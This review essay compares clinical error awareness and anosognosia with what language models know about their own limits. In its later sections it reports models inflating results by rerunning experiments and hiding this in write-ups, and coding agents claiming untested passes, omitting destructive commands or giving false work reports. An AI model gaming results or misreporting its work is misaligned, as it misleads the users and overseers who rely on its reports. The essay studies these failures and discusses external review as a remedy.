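Electrodes on the scalp pick up two signals after a person makes a mistake. The first, the error-related negativity, comes within about a tenth of a second and seems to originate near the anterior cingulate cortex. The second, the error positivity, comes about two to five tenths of a second after the mistake and is strongest further back on the head.

According to *Error awareness and the insula*, early studies found the first signal after all errors but the second only after errors that people noticed. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, confirmed the result for the second signal in 14 healthy adults, who pressed an extra key whenever they noticed a mistake. Results for the first signal are mixed. Some later studies found it weaker after unnoticed errors, while *Neural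 and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several that found no such link. Even a weaker signal could mean that the brain had registered the error.

In these studies, an "unnoticed" error is one that the person didn't report. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that researchers sort errors into aware and unaware by asking people to signal them. Someone who was unsure or forgot to press the key would count as unaware. This resembles the problem with patients who may suspect that they are paralysed but don't say so.

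People can also notice an error without the first signal. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked 33 healthy people to identify the middle letter in a row. The middle letter never called for the same key as the letters beside it, and the participants knew this. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants could not know the right answer on these trials, but they could tell that pressing the key for the side letters was a mistake. Most of them could report these mistakes, and the second signal appeared without the first.

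Dumsky and colleagues conclude that the brain has two independent systems for monitoring errors. One works much like a comparator, checking the response against the correct one, so it needs information about the correct response. The other can use any evidence that something has gone wrong. For example, the electrician may not know which three of the eight items he left out of his shopping, but he can still notice that the bag is too light to hold all eight.

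This means that emergent awareness requires more than the brain detecting an error. A patient could fail to notice a mistake because his brain never registered it, or because his brain registered it without making him aware of it. In the second case, the information might still make him more careful, which would be a form of implicit awareness. A patient with a faulty comparator might also learn to notice mistakes from other clues. Both ideas need testing in patients, especially those with paralysis, because the experiments involve pressing the wrong key, whereas a paralysed arm makes no movement.

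The evidence from brain trauma is limited. In *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness*, Logan, Hill and Larson (2015) had 24 people with moderate to severe injuries and 37 healthy people press a key for each word on a screen, except when a word came up twice in a row or its colour matched its meaning. Participants pressed a second key if they noticed a mistake. The second brain signal was larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones in both groups, and its size did not differ significantly between the groups. When these patients noticed an error, their brains seemed to respond much as healthy people's did. But they also did about as well as the healthy group on tests of memory and attention. The researchers left five patients out of the brain-signal analysis because they could not do the task properly or made too few errors of one kind. A patient who notices almost none of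 his errors would also be left out, because he would have too few noticed errors to analyse.

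## What language models know about their own limits

A language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training, it can answer questions, write code, or work as an agent that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

Language models also misjudge what they can do. Researchers can give a model the same question hundreds of times and record every number it computes on the way to an answer, which they cannot do with a patient. They have gathered four kinds of evidence: the model's general statements about its abilities, its predictions of how it will do on particular tasks, its recognition of its own errors, and internal signals that do not appear in its answers. These names avoid clinical terms because whether those terms fit language models is a separate question.

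### General statements about abilities

A general statement is a model's answer to a question about what it can do or how it usually behaves, rather than about a particular task. Researchers score the answer by comparing it with what the model does.

Researchers can be surest of the right answer when they have trained the behaviour into the model themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned several models, or trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples gave each model a habit but did not teach it to describe that habit. The researchers took their three settings from an earlier 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. After the training, they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

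| Habit | Model | Answers that matched the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Gemma-2-9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 85% |
| Getting another player to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 66% |
| Getting another player to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 56% |

The models described their habits fairly well, but perhaps not by examining them. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations had almost the same effect as the fine-tuning, with up to 87% of answers matching for insecure code. The fine-tuning may therefore have pushed the model towards insecurity in everything it writes, including its answers about itself. Asking the model about other programmers' code would be a useful control. If it also describes their code as insecure, its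 description of its own code would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

The models also showed no sign of a general ability to describe themselves. The list of numbers from the gambling model produced matching answers about code only 18–22% of the time, and the reverse swap worked 10–11% of the time.

*Strangers to Themselves: What Language Models Say About Themselves Is Generic* (2026) argues that when models have had no special habit trained into them, their statements about themselves may apply equally well to any other model. A model's statement that it sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes is probably true, but it would also be true of almost any other model. Researchers therefore have to check whether a model's statements fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models. Some models' assessments of their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily,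 were systematically the wrong way round.

The same paper tested whether more capable models have better self-knowledge. Across 12 models and settings, the accuracy of self-reports correlated with general capability at 0.48, which was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). The 95% interval, calculated by the method used earlier for O'Keeffe's data, runs from about −0.13 to 0.83. The study did not detect an effect of capability, but it does not rule out a large one.

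A general statement can also be close to the truth and still be useless. Suppose that three models solve 60%, 70% and 80% of a set of problems, and all three estimate their success rate at 70%. Their estimates are off by less than 7 percentage points on average, but do not help anyone choose between them. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models assess themselves from unreliable feedback, and found that assessments that looked accurate could hide differences in capability and did not necessarily predict later performance. The models could accurately repeat what they were told about their performance, but struggled to work it out from their own experience.

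Some information about a model's abilities shows in its behavior rather than in its statements. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic. A model could stop too early, continue past what it knew, or recall the right amount. All the models they tested could judge the right amount once they were large enough.

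### Forecasts before a task

A forecast is the probability of success that a model states for a specific task before it attempts that task. Researchers compare forecasts with results in two ways:

overconfidence = average forecast − actual success rate

AUROC = chance that a task the model solves has a higher forecast than a task it fails

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two measures can disagree completely, as they do for these two invented models, which each solve half their tasks:

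| | Forecast for tasks it solves | Forecast for tasks it fails | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 42.5 points | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A's forecasts of its own success are far too high, but it gives every task it completes a higher forecast than any task it fails. Model B's forecasts match its success rate on average, but they are no higher for the tasks it completes than for the ones it fails.

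In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most thorough recent study of such forecasts and used 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, warning that failure would be a very serious mistake, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task while making its forecast.

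Every model in the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success, but most still distinguished tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so we can't assume the latest ones are equally overconfident.

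A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model gave a forecast, accepted or declined, and learned the result of every contract it accepted. For a task with a probability of success p:

expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

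To maximise its average profit, a model should therefore accept whenever p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT 4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve and its forecasts fell only a little, so the main change was that it accepted fewer contracts. Model A in the table shows how accepting fewer tasks can raise profit. If it accepts tasks with a forecast above 80%, it takes them all and breaks even. If it raises that threshold to 92%, it takes only the tasks it can solve, even though its forecasts are the same.

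The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also did much better with experience, but every model stayed overconfident on average. Some of the improvement may have come from following instructions rather than learning from experience, because the prompt described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence and instructed the models to be "more judicious" in future.

The models' decisions closely matched their forecasts, which Barkan and colleagues take as a sign that the stated forecasts are genuine. That is reasonable, but each model gave its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so the forecast may have influenced the decision simply because it was already written.

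### Whose limits a forecast describes

A model can make good forecasts without knowing anything about itself, if it can tell which tasks are hard for every model. The contracts allowed this because, for most of the models, they came from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether a model has knowledge of its own limits that is specific to that model. On each of six benchmarks, it asked one model 20 times per question whether it would answer correctly, and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. It also asked many models once each whether they themselves would answer correctly, and averaged their yes-or-no answers. This average predicted the first model's success better than that model's own confidence did on five of the benchmarks, and about equally well on the sixth.

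The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors. A class's average opinion of an exam might predict a pupil's mark better than the pupil's own opinion, even if the pupil knows something the others don't. The result shows that any private knowledge a model has is small compared with the errors in its judgement, and there may be none.

In a more direct comparison, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. Qwen did better because it could answer more of the questions itself, scoring 83.5% on the test against Llama's 78.3%. When the researchers removed the answers to make this knowledge matter less, they again found little sign that a model had special access to whether its own answers were correct. *Looking Inward* (2024) had found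 that models had an advantage in predicting themselves, but they were predicting their behaviour, such as how they would respond to a hypothetical question, and not whether they would be right.

Training can greatly improve models' forecasts. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) fine-tuned ten models to predict their own accuracy on questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, their stated confidence was essentially unrelated to their accuracy. Most of Barkan's models did better than that, perhaps because the models and questions were different. After training, confidence matched accuracy much better in all ten models.

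After training, the models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but on less familiar questions it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. Consistent answers are often correct, but a model that gives the same wrong answer 19 times out of 20 will be confident in it. So the gains from training may be least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where people most need to know how likely the model is to be right.

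Training a model to judge its abilities can also change those abilities, so Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, scored each trained model against what it could do after training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, balanced accurate self-assessment and preserved skill better than training on correct examples did. The improvement carried over to the new kinds of problem they tried.

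All these numbers depend on the wording of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence shifts with the prompt and that most benchmarks use only one prompt. A small difference between two models' forecasts could disappear if the researchers rephrased the question.

### Errors during and after a task

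Error recognition means that a model flags or corrects a mistake during a task or just afterwards, or lowers its stated chance of success when the task is going wrong.

Barkan and colleagues measured the last of these in a third experiment. Ten models tried to fix 499 reported faults in real software projects. They could use their tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. They gave a final estimate after submitting their work.

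The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models worked through each task, but most did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT 4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first step. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

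The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. For example, a model's estimates might start at 70% for future successes and 60% for future failures, move to 90% and 65% halfway through, and finish at 95% and 90%. The gap would grow from 10 points to 25 and then shrink to 5. Several Sonnet models did significantly better again when the researchers asked about the finished work, so the models may have had evidence of failure that their running estimates did not reflect.

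A running estimate is a rough measure of error recognition, because a model's chance of success can rise even as it finds mistakes, provided it fixes them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested recognition of individual errors. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the share of correction that disappears when the error is in the model's answer:

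blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own answer / success after the same error from the user)

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21 / 0.60 = 65%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models and appeared even with trivial errors, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. Tsui tested two Claude models separately and found blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

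These models could correct the errors, since they did so when the errors came from the user. Tsui thinks they rarely learned to start a correction. In the training collections he checked for ordinary models, a typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which would lower the average from 64.5% to about 7%.

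There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. "Wait" may make a model doubt its correct answers too, so it counts as a cue to recognise errors only if it has much less effect after correct answers. The measure also combines detecting an error with correcting it, two abilities that *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits Li with separating. A model that noticed a mistake but could not fix it would score as badly as one that noticed nothing.

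The biggest limitation is that the researcher made the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. Even then, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest.

A model's final report may also omit what the model recognised during the task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. When they made little progress, both reran almost identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score.

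The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model in training. But in its final write-up it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement that human researchers had made, or 15% after allowing for the slowdown in training. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its method achieved no real one.

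Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent. Someone who read only the write-ups would have concluded that the models had not recognised the problem, so tests of error recognition need to cover the whole transcript. We can't estimate how often transcripts and write-ups differ in this way from two models on one task.

### Internal signals that the answer does not express

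An internal signal, in the sense used here, is information about an error or about the chance of being right that researchers can read from a model's activations but that its answer does not express. To find one, they usually train a probe, a simple formula that combines the activations h₁, h₂ and so on into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of an error = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The researchers train the probe on many examples with and without errors to find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. They then test it on new examples.

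Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave four models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers tested one model twice, with and without extended reasoning.

The probes almost perfectly distinguished problems with a planted error from the same problems without one, with AUROCs above 0.98. They also worked on types of error they had not been trained on. Yet without extended reasoning, none of the four models expressed doubt in any of its 258 answers. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave an extremely high or extremely low one, and their answers were wrong about equally often either way.

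This looks like a model that registers its errors without reporting them. But the same probes could not predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. They detected that an earlier number did not fit, not that the model was about to fail. Without extended reasoning, the models got only 23–31% of the problems right even without a planted error, so most of their failures had other causes.

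Other probes aim to predict whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied 3,020 attempts by a model that forecasts events. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe.

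A smaller gap is weak evidence of hidden self-knowledge. Anyone with a record of the model's past forecasts could reduce the gap without looking inside the model, by replacing each 0.93 with 0.70. It is harder to separate right forecasts from wrong ones with such substitutions. The model's stated probabilities separated them poorly on one set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.587.

A probe may also rely on the difficulty of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based only on features of the prompt, including the category of question. The probes were 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall and 2.5 points less accurate on questions about obscure subjects, and both differences were within the noise. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model's activations must contain its decision to refuse, because the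 model makes that decision, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, which also depends on the world.

The best way to rule out difficulty as an explanation is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. The activations added little to predictions across different questions once those predictions accounted for difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. However, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a confidence probe overlooked failures the paper classed as "capability gaps" more often than it overlooked near misses.

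Even a very accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information. In Goel's study, replacing the planted error with a new answer from the model made the probe signal an error much less often, but the final answers did not become noticeably more accurate. Researchers get better evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes such a study by Kumaran, in which models stated their confidence in an answer and later chose whether to commit to it or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma models, shifting the activations in a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the models abstained.

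The same paper reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction for stated confidence in a model's activations to be almost at right angles to the direction that predicted accuracy. The activations could therefore move far along the confidence direction with little change along the accuracy direction. Together, these results suggest that stated confidence helps guide a model's choices but poorly reflects the model's information about accuracy.

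### Several measures in the same model

Most of these studies cannot show whether one kind of self-knowledge can fail while another survives, because they measure only one kind, or measure different kinds in different models. The exceptions cover only pairs:

| Study | Measured in the same models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Strangers to Themselves* | General self-reports, and predictions for particular items | Neither was detectably better in more capable models |
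| Barkan and colleagues | Forecasts, and estimates during and after a task | Overconfident on both, but the models changed in different ways |
| Goel and colleagues | Internal signals, and stated confidence | Planted errors were visible to the probe but not in the answers |

*Strangers to Themselves* found a correlation with capability of 0.48 for general self-reports and 0.04 for predictions about particular items. With only 12 models and settings, the confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.60 and overlaps heavily with the interval for the first. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the two kinds of self-knowledge develop separately.

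Barkan and colleagues report the closest result to a double dissociation. The Sonnet models became less overconfident after failed contracts but more overconfident while working on software faults. GPT 4.1 showed roughly the reverse pattern. It learned almost nothing from failed contracts, but its estimates separated successes from failures significantly better at the end of a software task than at the start.

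The two experiments differed in too many ways for this comparison to settle much. In the contract experiment, the researchers told the models when they had failed and what to conclude from it, while in the software tasks the models had to find the signs of failure themselves. The two experiments also used different programming tasks. The contrast relies on two different measures as well, since GPT 4.1 did not become much less overconfident during the software tasks and only got better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

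The opposite of Goel's result, a model that reports its errors but has no internal trace of them, may be impossible. A model produces its words from its activations, so any information its answer gives about its errors must also have been in its activations. A simple probe could still miss that information because of the probe's own limitations.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) gives the same models four tests of self-awareness, which is a step towards a proper comparison, but the tests are hard to classify. In one, a model answers a question and then states, in a separate turn, whether it was able to answer correctly. The paper treats this as a measure of the model's general view of its knowledge. By the definitions used here, it is error recognition, because the model judges its performance on one question, after answering it.

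A better study would use the same tasks for every measure. Researchers could choose 50 kinds of programming problem, with 100 problems of each kind, and ask a model in general terms how good it is at each kind. For every problem, they would collect a forecast, estimates during and after the attempt, and a probe's prediction from the model's activations. They could repeat the questions in different words to measure how reliable each score was, and so how strongly two scores should correlate if they reflected the same thing. They could also alter the activations linked to one measure and check whether the others changed. If one intervention made a model's forecasts less accurate but left its error recognition intact, and another did the opposite, the two abilities would be separable in that model.

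## Whether the clinical vocabulary fits AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed one word from neurology. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" for the false statements that language models produce. Patients who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with invented details that they believe. *Confabulation* (2024) points out that "hallucination" suggests that a model has sensory experiences, because hallucinations are false perceptions.

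Researchers disagree about what the borrowed clinical term covers. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, exclude falsehoods that a model learned from its training data, because such a model is simply misinformed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes any wrong answer that persists through every change researchers make short of retraining the model, which would cover many of those falsehoods.

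Two recent papers apply the clinical term "anosognosia" to AI. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tests whether models can detect that someone has degraded them. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) distinguishes anosognosia in AI from anosodiaphoria, a lack of concern about a deficit. Nobody seems to have applied the terms "intellectual", "emergent" and "anticipatory" awareness to AI, so the mapping below is a proposal.

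### The case for borrowing the terms

The argument has four premises:

1. Clinicians define the terms by when and how a person's knowledge shows, not by what it is like to have that knowledge.
2. Researchers can give AI systems the same kinds of test.
3. The results can come apart within one system.
4. Different patterns of results call for different remedies.

If all four are true, the terms are useful for describing AI systems, whether or not those systems resemble patients in any other way.

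| Term | Evidence in a patient | Evidence in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual awareness | Says that his memory is bad and what follows from that | States a limit that it really has and what follows from that |
| Anticipatory awareness | Expects to forget things on this shopping trip | Gives low forecasts for the tasks that it will fail |
| Emergent awareness | Notices in the shop that he has lost track | Flags an error while it is working |
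| Implicit awareness | Holds the tray in the middle but denies the paralysis | Works around a limit that its answers do not acknowledge |

### What the words imply

To many readers, "awareness" means conscious experience, and nobody knows whether AI systems have any. *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the word for measurable capacities, but acknowledges doubts about whether these reflect anything conscious. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects to a similar "lightweight" account of introspection, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Zakharova argues that this account leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection.

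This objection mostly doesn't apply to the three levels, because a therapist needs no theory of consciousness to record that the electrician noticed a lapse in the shop. It applies more to the distinction between explicit and implicit awareness, because clinicians usually treat a patient's report as a sign of conscious experience. For an AI system, "explicit" can only mean "reported". Anyone who dislikes the implication of consciousness can write "self-knowledge" instead of "awareness" without changing the tests.

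"Deficit" is also a problem, because it usually means that someone has lost an ability. A model that could never multiply large numbers has a limit, but no earlier ability to compare it with. Izawa and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging four models through quantization, storing each parameter with 8 or 4 binary digits (bits) instead of 16. They then asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their parameters used. The models could not answer reliably.

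But these questions are harder than the ones doctors ask. Asking a model how many bits its parameters use is like asking the retired teacher which artery in her brain is blocked. She is anosognosic because she doesn't know her arm is paralysed. A closer equivalent would be to test whether the 4-bit version lowers its forecasts for problems that only the original model can solve.

Izawa and colleagues also note that brain injury damages monitoring that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed it. Developers would therefore have to build this monitoring, while therapists try to restore it. The researchers tried something like video treatment by giving each model its own writing to read, and it didn't help. However, the writing contained very little evidence of the damage, whereas a patient who watches a video can plainly see that her arm does not move. A probe given the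 writing could tell 16-, 8- and 4-bit models apart just under 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

"Emergent" is the worst of the clinical labels for describing AI systems. AI researchers use it for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, so "emergent awareness" would sound like a claim that larger models had become aware. "Error recognition" avoids this confusion. "Limit" is also usually more accurate than "deficit".

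### Whether the tests measure the same things

A model's statements about itself come from its training, so they may only reflect what people have written about AI. Statements learned from others can still show intellectual awareness. The electrician has it even if he knows his memory is bad only because his wife keeps telling him. But if he said only that people with head injuries tend to forget things, his therapist couldn't conclude that he knew his own memory was bad.

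Most models seem to be in that second position. *Strangers to Themselves* gave models the exact questions from tests of behaviour such as sycophancy and asked them to predict how they would behave. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

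Researchers can test the other levels without asking a model to describe itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* draws on research on animals to test whether models can use their own confidence to make decisions. It reports increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models introduced since early 2024.

The term "implicit awareness" is harder to apply to AI systems. Ackerman uses "implicit self-knowledge" for information about a model's accuracy that researchers extract with an external tool, but in patients, implicit awareness must have an effect, such as moving the teacher's hand to the middle of the tray. A brain scan can show the damage to her brain, but not that she is implicitly aware of her paralysis.

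Izawa and colleagues' most striking result is that a probe could tell almost perfectly from a model's activations whether the model used 16, 8 or 4 bits. This is more like seeing damage on a brain scan than seeing a patient allow for it when lifting a tray, because quantization alters the activations directly, whether or not the model registers that anything is wrong. The researchers also trained a small add-on that let models report their number of bits. It was always right for the quantization method used in training but failed on other methods, so it had learned to recognise particular traces rather than damage in general.

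"Decodable information" would be a better name for such findings. To show implicit awareness, researchers would need to find that the information changes how a model handles its limit, even though its answers do not acknowledge the limit.

The third premise, that the test scores do not all rise and fall together, is the weakest. Researchers have not settled how the levels relate in patients, and there is even less evidence from models. The tests can be useful without the fixed order of levels in the pyramid, but if a model's scores did all rise and fall together, one score would be enough.

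### A coding agent that cannot run its tests

Suppose three coding agents each have to fix a fault in a shop's payment software. The tests need a database, which the agents' computer does not have. All three change the code and finish with the same message, "Fixed. All tests pass." When asked in general terms, all three correctly say that they sometimes cannot run tests and that they cannot confirm a fix without running them.

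- **Agent A** never tries to run the tests.
- **Agent B** tries, gets a connection error and carries on without mentioning it.
- **Agent C** tries, writes in its working notes that the tests cannot run, and then sends the message.

Here is how each of the clinical schemes would classify them:

| Scheme | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Intellectual; emergent untested | Intellectual only | Intellectual and emergent |
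| Stored knowledge and online awareness | Sized up the task badly | Missed the failure during the task | Noticed the failure, but gave a wrong account afterwards |
| Explicit and implicit | No sign of either during the task | Implicit, if the error changed how it worked | Explicit in the notes but not in the message |
| Cognitive Awareness Model | The comparator had no failure to detect | Resembles executive anosognosia | Resembles mnemonic anosognosia, if it could no longer read its notes |
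| Belief updating | Had no new evidence | Gave the evidence too little weight | Revised its belief, but the message does not reflect this |

None of the three shows anticipatory awareness, since none foresaw the problem.

Agent C fits the clinical terms least well. The teacher gives the doctor one account of her arm, but an agent can write notes and a message that contradict each other. If Agent C could still read its notes when it wrote the message, the message was a false report rather than a sign of unawareness. Fukui describes a similar mismatch in AI systems that reviewed long documents. In some runs, a model accurately described a document's fault in its private record but approved the document in its final report.

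Real agents sometimes report tests they never ran. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 coding agents 18 times each and compared their final messages with their command logs. One measure counted runs in which an agent claimed tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most agents never did.

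Less blatant overstatement is common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found false or unsupported claims in 37% of them. In another of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but the user tried it immediately and it hung.

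AI agents also leave most of their work out of their final reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that a typical report referred to about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Some patients with anosognosia make a similar mistake when they plan to move a paralysed arm and feel it move. But the cause may be quite different for agents, because a plan is already a short list of steps that they can easily reuse in a report.

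Because Agents A, B and C sent identical messages, a developer has to read their logs to tell them apart. Asking the agents afterwards is less reliable because models tend to agree with users. Yang and colleagues collected 297 cases in which an agent admitted, after a user challenged it, that a claim was wrong or unsupported. Researchers would also have to challenge correct reports to see how often agents admit to errors they did not make.

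### Four ways to compensate

Each of Crosson's four types of compensation has an equivalent for coding agents. The last column follows from the awareness that each type requires.

| Compensation | What it would look like | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| External | A person or another program compares the message with the log | A, B and C |
| Situational | Before every final message, the agent runs the tests and copies in the result | A, B and C |
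| Recognition | When a test command fails, the agent stops and reports it | C |
| Anticipatory | The agent checks for a database before it starts, and asks someone else to run the tests | None of them |

This supports the fourth premise. Telling the agents to report any failure they notice might fix Agent C, but it would not help Agent B, which did not notice a failure, or Agent A, which had no failure to notice.

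Outside review has the best evidence behind it. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to find such claims. About one in 11 of its alarms was false. Yang's group both designed the program and decided which claims were unsupported, so it might score lower if other people judged the claims.

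Reviewers can probably focus on checking claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. All nine reports that conflicted with the records claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, although with so few reports the true rate of conflict could still be above 10%.

The reviewer also needs to see the whole record. In one of Fukui's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions between distant sections when one agent read the entire document. When five agents each read a part and the system combined their reviews, it found 15%.

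A fixed routine takes less effort than outside review, but it works only if the agent follows it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. A developer could instead have the software block any final message that lacks a test result, which would be external compensation because it doesn't depend on the agent following the routine.

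How often agents correct their own errors depends on how easy the errors are to detect. Tang and colleagues report that agents corrected themselves in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. The rate was 20% for malformed commands and similar errors, probably because an error message appears at once. Both figures may be too low, because the study included only problems that developers complained about, and developers had nothing to complain about if an agent quietly fixed its own mistake.

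Deferring in advance asks the most of the agent, and models' overconfident forecasts suggest that they would often fail to defer when they should.

Sometimes it is easier to make a mistaken belief harmless than to correct it. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much space it had left for text and took shortcuts as a result. The company Cognition enabled a much larger allowance but capped the model's use at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shortcuts stopped.

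### An outdated self-image

The bookkeeper with Alzheimer's disease has what Lenzoni and colleagues call a "petrified" self-image, so she still describes herself as she was 20 years ago. Language models might have a similar problem, because much of the text they learn from is older than they are. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Fable 5 end in January 2026. Text written before a model existed can describe earlier models, but it contains no observations of how the new one behaves.

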